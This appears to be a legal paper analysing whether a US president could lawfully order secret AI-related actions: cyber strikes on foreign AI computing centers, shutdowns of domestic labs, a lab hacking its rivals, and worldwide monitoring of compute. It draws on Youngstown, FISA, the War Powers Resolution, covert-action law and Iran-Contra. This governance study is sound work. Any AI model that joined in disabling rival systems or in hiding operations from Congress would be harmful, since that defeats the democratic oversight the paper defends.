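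Judges are also slower to infer a prohibition in foreign affairs. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Iran claims case, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress's failure to delegate a specific power does not imply "congressional disapproval," especially in foreign policy and national security. Congress's silence about AI attacks on foreign computing centers is therefore weak evidence that it opposes them.

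Action B, the secret shutdown of private American centers, is much closer to the 1952 steel seizure. A president who sent officials in with a secret order would act as if Congress had never let the requisition power lapse, and would avoid the proclamation that the communications statute requires. His lawyers would say that Congress never considered uncontrollable AI, and that letting a power lapse is not the same as voting it down. That is a fair point, but when Truman's lawyers made a similar one about the Korean War, Frankfurter answered that "[t]he need for new legislation does not enact it."

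Frankfurter also declined to say what he would have thought of a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. A president could order a shutdown on those terms, but would have to tell Congress about it.

### Attacks on computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a "protected computer" without authorization by transmitting a program or command. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so disabling a rival's model would qualify even if the hardware were unharmed. Protected computers include machines abroad whose use affects American commerce or communication. A first offense that causes at least $5,000 in losses can bring ten years in prison, and one that recklessly causes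 a death can bring life. Taking information from a protected computer without authorization is a separate crime.

Actions A, C and D all involve this kind of conduct. The computers in a foreign military center with no outside connection might not meet the definition of a protected computer, but those in most large centers would.

The act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The exemption does not name the armed forces, who carry out action A. It also covers only activity that is already lawfully authorized, so a president cannot use it as a source of authority.

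The president could give the operation to an intelligence agency instead. His lawyers would then have to describe destroying another state's equipment as intelligence or protective activity, and the covert action statute would add further limits. If he kept the operation in the military, his lawyers would argue that courts do not usually read a general criminal law to bind the government in its sovereign functions. The Supreme Court recognized such a presumption in *Nardone v. United States* (1937) but still held that a ban on wiretapping bound federal agents.

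A better argument comes from 10 U.S.C. 394, the statute on military cyber operations. Congress would hardly have affirmed that the military may conduct such operations if it thought every one of them was a felony. A court would probably accept this argument for a lawfully authorized operation, but the hacking law does not settle whether the president had the authority to approve the operation.

The Pentagon has taken a broad view of that authority. *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (Ney, 2020) is a speech Ney gave as the Defense Department's general counsel. According to Lawfare, he claimed that the Constitution lets the president order operations that advance national interests, at least if they fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense, and go further to defend the nation. But Picard argued in the *National Security Law Journal* that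 service members who obey such orders might be personally liable under the hacking law, which lets victims sue, and that Congress should revise the law.

Action C, in which a laboratory attacks its rivals, is a simpler case. The laboratory is neither kind of agency, no official takes part, and the owners of the damaged systems have not consented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, the act ostensibly makes it a crime even for the victim of an intrusion to "hack back" into the intruder's computer, and some legislators have introduced bills to change that. If a company would need a new statute to strike back at an attacker, a president cannot use a secret memorandum to authorize it to attack competitors that have attacked nobody.

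### Monitoring communications and stored data

Action D, the permanent monitoring of the world's large computing facilities, faces restrictions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). FISA and three chapters of the criminal code set out procedures for collecting communications and related data. Section 1812 makes those procedures the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance and intercepting domestic communications. Congress can add other means only by expressly authorizing them in a statute.

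Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, also sets the penalties. An official who intentionally conducts electronic surveillance outside those routes faces up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum before 2024. An American whom the government has watched unlawfully can recover at least $10,000 or $1,000 per day, whichever is more. A wartime exception lets the president go without a court order, but only for 15 days after Congress declares war.

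Congress tightened the rule after a dispute much like the one action D would start. President George W. Bush had secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept communications into and out of the United States without the court approval FISA requires. His administration argued that the 2001 authorization of force implicitly allowed the program, and that FISA would be unconstitutional if it prohibited it. In a letter to Congress that Rosen quotes, fourteen academics and former officials accepted that the president might have had the power if Congress had not legislated on the subject. But because Congress had, they argued, he could disregard the statute only if his authority was exclusive.

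In 2008 Congress added a requirement that authorization for domestic surveillance be express, so a government lawyer can no longer find it in a general authorization of force. The part of action D that intercepts domestic communications would therefore fall into category three unless officials followed the statutory procedures. A traditional FISA order would not help much, because a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and action D covers every large facility regardless of who owns it.

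The president has more room to act on the foreign part. *Public Law 95-511* (1978), the original FISA, did not restrict the collection of foreign intelligence from foreign or international communications by means other than electronic surveillance as the act defines it. The government could also try to design the system to measure only power use and chip activity and argue that it intercepts no communications, but that would be a different program from action D, which inspects the data itself.

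### Soldiers inside the United States

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the laws, except where the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Jackson cited this ban in *Youngstown* as evidence that Congress decides when the military may act as an instrument of domestic policy.

The Supreme Court relied on the act in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), which arose when President Trump tried to deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area. The statute he invoked applies when the president cannot execute federal law with "regular forces." The government assumed the phrase meant civilian law enforcement, as Just Security recounts, but the Court asked for further briefs after Marty Lederman, a law professor, argued otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025) reports that the majority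 thought the phrase "likely refers to the regular forces of the United States military."

That reading raised the question of whether the military could lawfully execute the laws in Illinois. According to *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois* (Richardson, 2025), the majority found that the government had not identified any authority for it. The president had not invoked a statutory exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, and the government had not shown that the inherent power it claimed to protect federal personnel and property allowed the deployment. The ruling was preliminary, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissented.

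Suppose the president in action B sends soldiers instead of civilian officials. The government might argue that the soldiers are protecting national security rather than executing the laws, since the owners have broken none. But then the soldiers are taking control of private property on the president's order alone. Jackson wrote that commanding the military does not include a prerogative, "without support of law," to seize property because the armed forces need it.

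The Insurrection Act is the best-known exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, but it concerns rebellion, obstruction of the law and similar disorder. It also requires a proclamation ordering the people involved to disperse. The Posse Comitatus Act would not apply to civilian agents, although they would still need authority for the shutdown. It also does little to limit action A, because the executive branch has long maintained that it does not apply outside the United States.

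### The War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, is the hardest statute to classify for action A. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of the date the report was submitted or the date it was due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress authorizes the operation or extends the deadline. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

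Presidents have found ways around the deadline. Of the 127 reports they submitted between 1975 and 2009, only one cited the clause that starts the 60-day period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. President Gerald Ford sent that report about the 1975 rescue of the merchant ship Mayaguez, after the fighting was already over. The Congressional Research Service adds that presidents sometimes used forces in hostile situations without any formal report. Congress once started the 60-day period itself, for the Marines in Lebanon in 1983.

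The best-known dispute over the word "hostilities" concerns Libya. The United States began air strikes there on March 19, 2011, and President Barack Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours. The 60 days ran out in May, and the operation continued without authorization. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee in June that it did not amount to hostilities. He said the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using modest military means. Lawyers at the Pentagon and in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, had reportedly disagreed. The House refused either to authorize the operation or to cut off money for it, and it went on until October.

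Koh's argument partly fits action A, because no American crosses a border and the operators are probably in no immediate danger. But Koh relied on all four circumstances together, and an attack that cripples a major rival's AI industry could lead to a much larger war. A lawyer who cites him on the operators' safety would also have to show why the risk of escalation doesn't defeat the argument.

An earlier objection is that the resolution covers only the "introduction" of armed forces into hostilities, and sending software over a network doesn't introduce any forces. Patell and Guest point out a similar gap in one of the failed reform bills, which defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week. An AI first strike might not meet either part of that definition. The counterargument is that Congress was concerned with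 presidents starting wars, and a country can start a war with software alone.

The 60-day limit would have little effect on action A even if it applied, because an attack that takes an hour leaves nothing to withdraw. The provisions that matter apply before the attack. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance." Section 2(c), quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015), recognizes only three grounds for introducing forces into hostilities, and action A has none of them: a declaration of war, specific statutory authorization, or a national emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces.

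If section 2(c) is binding, action A is in category three as soon as it counts as hostilities. Presidents have treated the section as a statement of Congress's opinion because Congress put it under the heading of purpose and policy. They also argue that a 60-day limit would make little sense unless the president could begin some operations alone. But section 8 provides that the resolution does not alter the president's constitutional authority or give him any that he lacked, so the time limit cannot authorize 60 days of operations that the Constitution does not let him begin alone.

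Section 8 also rules out many of the sources of authority that counsel considered in step one. It bars anyone from inferring authority to enter hostilities from an appropriation, a treaty or any other law unless Congress specifically authorizes the use of force and declares that it is doing so for the purposes of the resolution. Section 394 on cyber operations contains no such declaration, and funding for the Pentagon's AI systems does not supply that authority either.

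In 2000, OLC concluded that Congress had authorized President Bill Clinton's air war over Kosovo by funding it, despite this rule, because one Congress cannot dictate how a later one must express itself. The principle is sound, but members of Congress knew about the bombing when they voted. They could not mean to authorize an operation that a president was hiding from them.

### What is left after the subtraction

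Once a prohibition applies, the president can win only by showing that his power is exclusive. Two Supreme Court cases show what that takes.

Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, faced trial at Guantanamo Bay before one of the military commissions that President Bush had created by order. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court ruled five to three against the government because the commissions did not comply with the limits Congress had set in the code of military justice, including its requirement to follow the law of war. In footnote 23, which Rosen quotes, the majority wrote that whatever power the president might have if Congress had not acted, he "may not disregard limitations" that Congress imposes "in proper exercise of its own war powers." The government did not argue otherwise. A few months later, Congress passed a statute authorizing commissions.

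In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), by contrast, the Court sided with the president over Congress. Congress had passed a law allowing American citizens born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace. Menachem Zivotofsky's parents asked for this, and the State Department refused because successive presidents had declined to recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that the president alone decides which foreign states and governments the United States recognizes, and that Congress could not make him contradict his position in a passport. Harrington (2017), in *Zivotofsky II and National Security Decisionmaking at the Lowest Ebb*, writes that the Court had never before upheld a president's disregard of a statute in foreign relations.

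The two decisions are consistent. The Constitution gives Congress several powers over military justice and none that plainly covers recognition, so subtracting Congress's powers from the president's left Bush without authority to act but left Obama with the authority he needed. The remaining dispute is over how much of a military operation falls under the president's exclusive power, as recognition does.

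Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, argue that very little of the president's power as commander in chief is beyond Congress's control. They found little evidence from the founding period that Congress could not regulate the conduct of a military campaign. For most of American history, they write, presidents who disliked such a statute complied with it or interpreted it generously, and it became common for presidents to openly claim a right to disregard one only after the mid-twentieth century. The one exception they accept is that Congress may not transfer command from the president to someone else.

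Jackson's own experience supports them up to a point. In a footnote in *Youngstown*, he recalled advising Roosevelt in 1940 that a statute allowed him to trade old destroyers to Britain, but that Congress had prohibited the transfer of some smaller boats, which the United States then kept. Harrington is less impressed by this episode and thinks the destroyer deal probably broke the law too.

Defenders of a presidential power that statutes cannot limit often start with Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress may legislate for the conduct of war, except in ways that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." John Yoo went much further in an OLC memorandum two weeks after September 11, writing that no statute could limit the president's judgment about a terrorist threat or the amount, method and timing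 of the force used in response. On this view, Congress can withhold money or impeach the president, but it cannot direct his operations. Defenders also make the practical argument that 535 legislators cannot run a war, and that a law written in peacetime may prove disastrous in an emergency Congress did not foresee.

The practical argument is a reason for Congress to leave a commander some discretion. It does not show that Congress must do so, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to make rules for the armed forces and for captures. Chase's exception is also narrower than Yoo's claim. It protects the conduct of a campaign, but action A would begin a new conflict.

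Jackson's scheme assumes that Congress and the president share some powers, and that Congress always wins when they disagree over a shared power. Rosen calls the second assumption "categorical congressional supremacy" and says that Jackson never justified it. The Constitution expressly makes federal law supreme over state law, but it has no express rule for conflicts between Congress and the commander in chief. American law also settles conflicts between authorities in other ways, including rules based on timing and tests that weigh several factors. Rosen does not claim that Jackson chose wrongly, but he wants courts to compare what each institution does well before they commit to an answer.

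Rosen concedes that footnote 23 of *Hamdan* was necessary to the result, but thinks it deserves less weight because nobody had argued the point. That is a good reason for a scholar to reopen the question. It is less useful to a lawyer advising a president, who would be relying on a rule the Supreme Court has not adopted. Some of the alternatives would also work badly in practice. When a statute conflicts with a treaty, for example, courts follow whichever came later. If they applied that rule to a conflict between a statute and a presidential action, a president could escape any statute by acting after Congress had passed it.

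### Is an AI strike like recognizing a state?

The president's lawyers would cite *Zivotofsky* more for its reasoning than for its result. The Court relied partly on the president's duty to receive ambassadors, but also on historical practice and on what it called functional considerations: the country needs a single position on recognition, and one person can act with more secrecy and speed than a legislature. Harrington argues that this reasoning favors the president in future disputes, such as those over covert action and electronic surveillance. He also expects executive branch lawyers to read the case broadly whatever the courts do, and notes that such disputes often never reach a judge. A secret AI strike would fit a broad reading well because it depends on speed and secrecy.

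Michael Glennon, a scholar quoted by Harrington, thinks nothing in the decision makes a president more likely to win outside of recognition. The Court refused to hold that the president controls all foreign policy, and it emphasized that Congress makes the laws even in foreign affairs. If speed and secrecy were enough to make a power exclusive, Congress could regulate almost no military operations, and *Hamdan* would be hard to explain.

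Action A is also a different kind of act from recognition, which states the position of the United States toward another government. Action A destroys a foreign government's property and may bring a military response, and Congress has regulated this kind of conduct since the 1790s. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a ship under a presidential order that went beyond what Congress had authorized. More recently, Congress has legislated on cyber operations. An AI strike therefore looks much more like the use of force than like recognition, and a court would probably not find that the president has exclusive power to launch one in peacetime.

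The president would keep some exclusive authority over the operation. If Congress had authorized force against the foreign state, it probably could not choose the hour of the attack or put a committee in charge of the operators. Jackson said he would give the president "the widest latitude" in commanding force against the outside world, but not when a president turned that force inward over a lawful dispute between industry and labor. The owners in action B have broken no law either. The president also could not justify action B by claiming that action A, the foreign operation, had given him war powers at home. Truman's lawyers made that argument about the troops in Korea, and Jackson wrote that he could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming."

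## Step three: what if Congress is silent or was never told?

If counsel finds no statute in the first two steps that authorizes or forbids the order, the order belongs in category two. Action A, the military's secret strike on a foreign state's computing centers, could fall there if a court agreed that sending software over a network does not introduce armed forces into hostilities. The president would then have to rely on his independent powers, the subject of step four. His lawyers would want more support than that, and would probably start with Jackson's remark that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may sometimes "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone.

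They would use that remark to build an argument from acquiescence. Congress acquiesces when it knows about a practice and fails to object, and courts sometimes treat that failure as evidence that the practice is lawful. Lawyers rely heavily on this argument in foreign affairs, where few disputes reach a judge. *The Deep English Roots of Using the Custom and Tradition* (Mortenson, 2025) calls a 2024 book by the law professor Curtis Bradley the standard reference on how custom has defined the president's relationship with Congress.

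### How silence becomes evidence

Frankfurter argued in *Youngstown* that a government's consistent practice can give meaning to the Constitution's general words, including "executive Power." But the practice had to be systematic and unbroken, "long pursued to the knowledge of the Congress and never before questioned." His model was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). President William Howard Taft had closed public oil lands to private claims, although a statute left them open. The Court upheld the closure after counting 252 earlier orders that had set land aside without statutory authority. Congress had known about such orders for decades and left them in place.

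Truman's lawyers claimed a similar tradition of seizing factories, and Frankfurter checked it case by case. Woodrow Wilson's eleven seizures did not support the claim, because Wilson had cited statutes as his authority. Roosevelt made twelve before Congress passed a seizure law in June 1943, but existing law covered three and six came after Congress had declared war. That left three, all from the second half of 1941. Frankfurter thought three isolated seizures were too few to count as a practice, and he saw no sign that Congress had accepted them over time. A president who orders a decisive AI action would have even less precedent to rely on.

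*Dames & Moore v. Regan* shows what a successful claim needs. Dames & Moore, an American company, sued over about $3.4 million it said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it for studying the site of a planned nuclear plant. Under the hostage settlement, President Ronald Reagan suspended such lawsuits and sent the claims to an arbitration tribunal, though no statute authorized the suspension. In Justia's text of the opinion, the Court explains that whether a president may act in such a case depends on all the circumstances that might shed light on Congress's views, and it had considerable evidence of those views.

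Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments without asking the Senate, including at least ten times since 1952. Congress knew about this practice, because in 1949 it had created a commission to distribute the money and had repeatedly amended the law to cover new settlements. It also held hearings on the Iranian agreement and passed nothing against it. Even with this record, the Court warned that past practice "does not, by itself, create power." The practice only raised a presumption that Congress had consented.

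The Court found further support in the Hostage Act of 1868, which it read as a sign that Congress accepts broad presidential discretion when a foreign state acts with hostility. A lawyer defending action A might cite the act for the same purpose. But the act allows only means "not amounting to acts of war," and it requires the president to give Congress all the facts as soon as practicable.

The government later tried to extend this precedent and lost in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom state authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to.

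The majority in *Medellin* said that acquiescence matters only in category two. It put Bush's memorandum in category three because the Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not take effect as domestic law without further legislation. It added that the acquiescence argument would have failed anyway. Congress had stayed silent after earlier international rulings, but no president had used those rulings to override state law. The government could not name any earlier order of this kind to state courts, and had called the memorandum "unprecedented action" in another case.

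After *Medellin*, the president's lawyers need a precedent that resembles the act they are defending. They might cite Stuxnet for action A. This computer worm wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and journalists traced it to the United States and Israel. It was a secret use of software to cause physical damage in peacetime. But Stuxnet slowed one country's enrichment program for a limited time, while action A would put a rival state out of the AI race for years. Neither government has officially acknowledged the worm, so the lawyers would also have to prove what Congress knew about it. An operation big enough to change the balance of power is unlikely to have a close precedent.

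Silence may mean little even when Congress is well informed. Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, trace the usual argument for treating silence as agreement to James Madison's expectation that Congress and the president would each guard their own powers. If they did, a Congress that did not object would probably have agreed. But political scientists have found that members of Congress today often put their party ahead of their institution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. Bradley and Morrison still think past practice can count, but they want lawyers to explain why it should count in a given dispute, whether that reason depends on acquiescence, and how anyone can tell that Congress acquiesced. War powers are one of their three case studies.

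### Why a secret act gains nothing from silence

The argument against a secret order is that Congress's silence counts in a president's favor only if Congress knew what he was doing. If that is right, a president cannot gain authority from Congress's silence about an act he hid from it.

The cases strongly support counting Congress's silence as consent only when Congress knew what the president was doing. Frankfurter made knowledge a condition, and the Court relied on it in *Midwest Oil*, *Dames & Moore* and *Medellin*. The requirement also follows from treating silence as consent, because people don't consent by keeping quiet about something they had no chance to object to.

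A president's lawyer could answer that Jackson wrote of inertia and indifference, and that neither requires knowledge of a particular act. Members of Congress have heard for years that AI could upset the balance of power, and they have passed no general law on its use against other states. The lack of a law helps the president by keeping his order out of category three, but he still needs a legal source for his power to act, and Congress's failure to legislate does not give him one.

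Congress's silence may not mean consent, even when Congress knows the facts. Congress took no action after Truman reported the steel seizure, and the Court did not treat this as approval, given Congress's 1947 vote.

The argument removes one kind of support for a secret order and leaves the president with whatever powers the Constitution gives him, but it does not prove that the order is unlawful. Congress could also approve the act after learning of it. Justice William Douglas noted in *Youngstown* that Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, and that Congress ratified this in 1863. Congress could have refused, and prisoners could then have gone back to court. Congress would have much less choice about a decisive AI action, because refusing to approve it would not restore the old balance of power.

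The government would do better to challenge the premise that Congress does not know. Its lawyers could point out that Congress has known for decades that presidents act covertly. Congress began requiring presidents to approve and report covert operations in 1974, set up committees to oversee them, and has never banned them. This is a convincing case of acquiescence for familiar operations, such as secretly funding a foreign newspaper, because Congress knows what they involve and has decided to tolerate them.

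Under *Medellin*, a lawyer cannot use a general practice to justify an act of a different kind. Congress can know that presidents sometimes influence events abroad in secret without knowing that one might permanently cripple another great power's AI industry. Congress also accepted covert action on terms that include telling some of its members, so a president who tells nobody cannot rely on that practice.

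The lawyers could also point out that Congress funds classified programs. An appropriation is an act of Congress, so this is an argument for implied authorization, and it would move the order toward category one. The argument is strongest when a committee has read a classified description of the system and its planned use before Congress votes for the money. In most cases the funding shows only that Congress wanted the military to have the system.

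Congress has also limited what anyone can infer from intelligence spending. Under section 3094 of Title 50, an intelligence agency may spend appropriated money on an activity only if Congress specifically authorized the money for that activity, or if officials meet other conditions, which usually include notifying the committees. No agency may fund a covert action until the president has approved the action in the required form.

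Some weapons programs are so secret that most members of Congress don't know what they are funding. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in special access programs. Patell and Guest explain that the Secretary of Defense can waive ordinary reporting for some of these programs and share information only with the chair, the ranking member and two staff members of each defense and intelligence committee. They suggest barring such waivers for weapons derived from AI. As long as waivers are available, a vote on the defense budget is poor evidence of what the rest of Congress knew.

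### Does the covert action statute apply?

Congress has legislated on covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50, defines it as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, in which the government intends to hide its role. Action A fits this definition closely. The statute applies to every department and agency, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that its reporting rules extend to cyber capabilities used in a covert action.

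Action B, the shutdown of private American centers, is a harder fit because it takes place at home and the owners know the government is responsible. The government could hardly defend it under the statute anyway. Action D, the permanent monitoring of large computing facilities, probably falls under an exception for activities meant primarily to acquire intelligence. The general rules in section 3091 of the U.S. Code would still entitle the intelligence committees to information about it, and they also require the president to report any illegal intelligence activity to the committees promptly.

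The most important exception for action A covers "traditional diplomatic or military activities." When Congress enacted it in 1991, House and Senate negotiators explained that they meant operations under a military commander, connected with current or expected hostilities, where the government would acknowledge its role in the operation as a whole. Action A does not fit that explanation because the government plans to hide its role forever. But 10 U.S.C. 394 now treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities for this purpose. If action A qualifies, the Pentagon can carry it out without following section 3093. Even then, the Secretary of Defense would have to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation.

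Relying on the exception may also weaken the president's position on the War Powers Resolution. A lawyer who defends action A as a military operation in preparation for hostilities will find it harder to argue in court that the resolution does not apply because no hostilities were in prospect.

### What the president must write down

If section 3093 applies, the president must make a finding, a written determination that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time, and he must turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. Apart from this exception, he cannot approve an operation that has already happened. He therefore cannot authorize a covert action just by nodding at the end of a briefing, although a company's executives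 may never see more than the nod.

The finding must name every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the president expects to use outsiders (people or organizations that are neither part of the government nor its contractors), but it does not have to name them.

This clause creates a problem for the laboratory in action C, which attacks its rivals while holding a secret presidential memorandum. If the laboratory acts on behalf of the United States to influence conditions abroad, the operation is a covert action, and the memorandum must meet all the requirements of a finding. If it acts only for itself, the statute does not apply, and the memorandum is not a finding. The laboratory's lawyers cannot claim government protection for the operation and still call it private when the committees ask for information.

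Even a perfect finding "may not authorize any action that would violate the Constitution or any statute," so counsel must still check the action against the prohibitions in step two. Because a finding is a form of authorization, it may help an intelligence agency that relies on the hacking law's exemption for lawfully authorized intelligence activity. But it cannot extend that exemption to a private laboratory or override the rules on domestic surveillance or the War Powers Resolution.

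Congress also prohibited any covert action intended to influence "United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media." A president could not use a persuasive AI system to win American voters or legislators over to his policy toward a rival state, even if the rest of the campaign took place abroad. The prohibition depends on intent, so foreign propaganda that happens to reach American readers does not necessarily violate it. Action A would violate it if officials tried to keep Congress from investigating by planting a false story in the American press about a power failure.

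### Whom the president must tell

The president must ordinarily report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after he approves it and before the operation begins. Under Section 3091, officials do not need the committees' approval to start, but members who object can argue with the president in private or try to cut off the money.

In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, the president can limit the report to the Gang of Eight: the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. He must give them written reasons for limiting access and notify the other committee members that a finding exists, with a general description of it. After 180 days, he must either give both committees access to the finding or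 send the eight a new statement of reasons.

The president may also give no notice beforehand. He must then explain why he waited and "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion," a phrase Congress did not define.

A president cannot avoid all this by relying on an old, broadly worded finding, because he must notify the same members in writing of any significant new undertaking under it. To decide what is significant, he has to consider the risk to life, the cost, and the damage to diplomatic relations if the operation became public. An AI strike on another major power would raise all of these concerns.

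Patell and Guest worry that the Gang of Eight procedure, the open-ended delay, and the president's ability to renew restrictions every 180 days could keep Congress uninformed about an AI first strike "indefinitely." They propose that Congress replace "timely" with a fixed period, end the renewals, and require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action could amount to a use of force.

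Their worry about most members is justified, because a president could keep renewing the restrictions for years. But they do not mention the general description that the other committee members must receive. They also say the president has 48 hours after approval to notify the committees, but the statute sets that limit for putting an emergency decision in writing. The clause on delayed notice is more dangerous, because a president who uses it tells nobody at first, not even the eight leaders.

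The Gang of Eight procedure is lawful, but a briefing under it is weak evidence that Congress acquiesced. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers described notifications in an earlier period as oral, often cursory, and limited to the committees' leaders and one or two senior staff members. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on President George W. Bush's secret surveillance program. He then handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney saying that he could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or lawyers, and he kept a copy. Rockefeller had doubts about the program but could not raise them in the Senate, and eight members in his position cannot consent for the other 527.

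### Does the statute grant power or only regulate it?

On its text, section 3093 regulates a power that has to come from somewhere else. It begins by providing that the president "may not authorize" a covert action unless he makes the required determination. It does not provide that he may conduct any covert action that meets its conditions. The ban on violating other statutes supports this reading, since Congress would not normally give a president a broad new power and leave every existing limit in place.

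The government can reasonably reply that Congress would not have written rules for covert action, created committees to receive the findings and funded the operations if it believed presidents had no authority to order them. *Dames & Moore* allows this kind of inference, because the Court there relied on laws that assumed a presidential power without granting it. Since 1947, Congress has also let the president direct the CIA to perform other functions related to intelligence, and executive lawyers have long read that as authority for covert action. A modest operation comes close to category one if it has a proper finding, notice to both committees and money Congress approved for it.

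The inference does not cover every operation a president can call covert. Section 3093 does not mention hostilities, so it cannot meet the test in section 8 of the War Powers Resolution. If action A amounts to hostilities, a finding and full notice would satisfy the covert action statute but would not authorize the strike.

A president who ignores the statute is in a much worse position. If action A is a covert action and he orders it without a finding, he has done what Congress prohibited, and the order falls into category three. The same is true if he makes a finding but never reports it. His lawyers would then have to claim exclusive power, arguing that Congress cannot require a president to tell anyone about such an operation.

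### The Manhattan Project

Defenders of a secret AI program are likely to cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about $2 billion, which the Army hid in general accounts for engineering and production. Congress voted for these accounts without knowing what much of the money would buy.

In February 1944, after the Army had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers told the Speaker of the House and the House leaders of both parties about the project. They told four senators in June. Truman, then a senator leading an investigation of military spending, had asked about one of the project's plants in 1943 but dropped the inquiry at Stimson's request. He did not learn what the project was for until he became president in April 1945.

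The hidden funding is a real precedent for secrecy, because congressional leaders helped to fund a weapon that could change the balance of power and did not tell their colleagues. It is a much weaker precedent for authority, because Congress had declared war on Japan and Germany in December 1941 and directed the president to use the armed forces and the government's resources against both countries. Roosevelt and Truman kept a weapon secret during a war that Congress had publicly declared, whereas in action A Congress has not chosen a war or an enemy.

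Long after 1945, Congress also began requiring specific authorization for intelligence spending. A president who hid an AI program in general accounts today might therefore break a law that did not exist when Stimson did something similar.

### Iran-Contra and the meaning of "timely"

In 1985 and 1986, officials in the Reagan administration secretly arranged missile sales to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. They diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had restricted aid to them. On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed a finding that authorized the missile transfers and ordered the CIA's director, William Casey, not to tell Congress until further notice. Members learned of the sales nearly ten months later, in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

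Casey continued to negotiate with Congress about notice during those months. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes an informal agreement between him and leaders of the Senate intelligence committee on how he would report covert actions. In 1986 they added a promise of prior notice whenever the government would supply significant military equipment for the first time in an ongoing operation. They reportedly signed it several months after Reagan approved the missile transfers. The senators believed they were tightening oversight, but the president had already decided not to tell them about the most important operation.

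The law at the time also required a president who gave Congress no advance notice to inform it in "a timely fashion." On December 17, 1986, OLC concluded that Reagan had complied. Its head, Charles Cooper, wrote that the phrase left the president almost complete discretion over when to notify Congress, and that he could wait as long as the initiative's success depended on secrecy. Cooper based this largely on the president's constitutional role in foreign affairs.

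His argument has some force for a hostage negotiation, where a leak might get people killed and the need for secrecy ends when the hostages come home. But it would make the requirement meaningless for action A, because the government intends to hide its role in that operation permanently, and on Cooper's reading the right time to tell Congress might never come. A clause that requires the president to "fully inform" the committees cannot sensibly be read to let him never inform them. An OLC opinion can guide officials who carry out an order, but no court has to follow it.

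Congress rewrote the statute in response in 1991. Reagan had signed a finding in December 1985 to cover an earlier shipment after the fact, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the finding. The new law required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones. Private middlemen had played a large part in the arms sales, and the law also required presidents to disclose whether they planned to use outsiders.

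However, Congress left "timely" undefined. President George H. W. Bush had told senators in 1989 that if he did not give notice in advance, he expected to give it within a few days. He added that he would rely on his constitutional authority if he ever waited longer. His assurance gives Congress a better measure of "timely" than Cooper's opinion does, but it described only his own intentions and does not bind his successors.

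### Late and partial notice in 2025 and 2026

Disputes over notice continued under President Trump. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Republican leaders in Congress received advance notice, but Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said they did not. That October, Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorized CIA operations in Venezuela. Later that month, officials briefed Republican senators, but not Democrats, on military strikes against boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that the administration had not notified Congress beforehand, and Trump said that Congress tended to leak.

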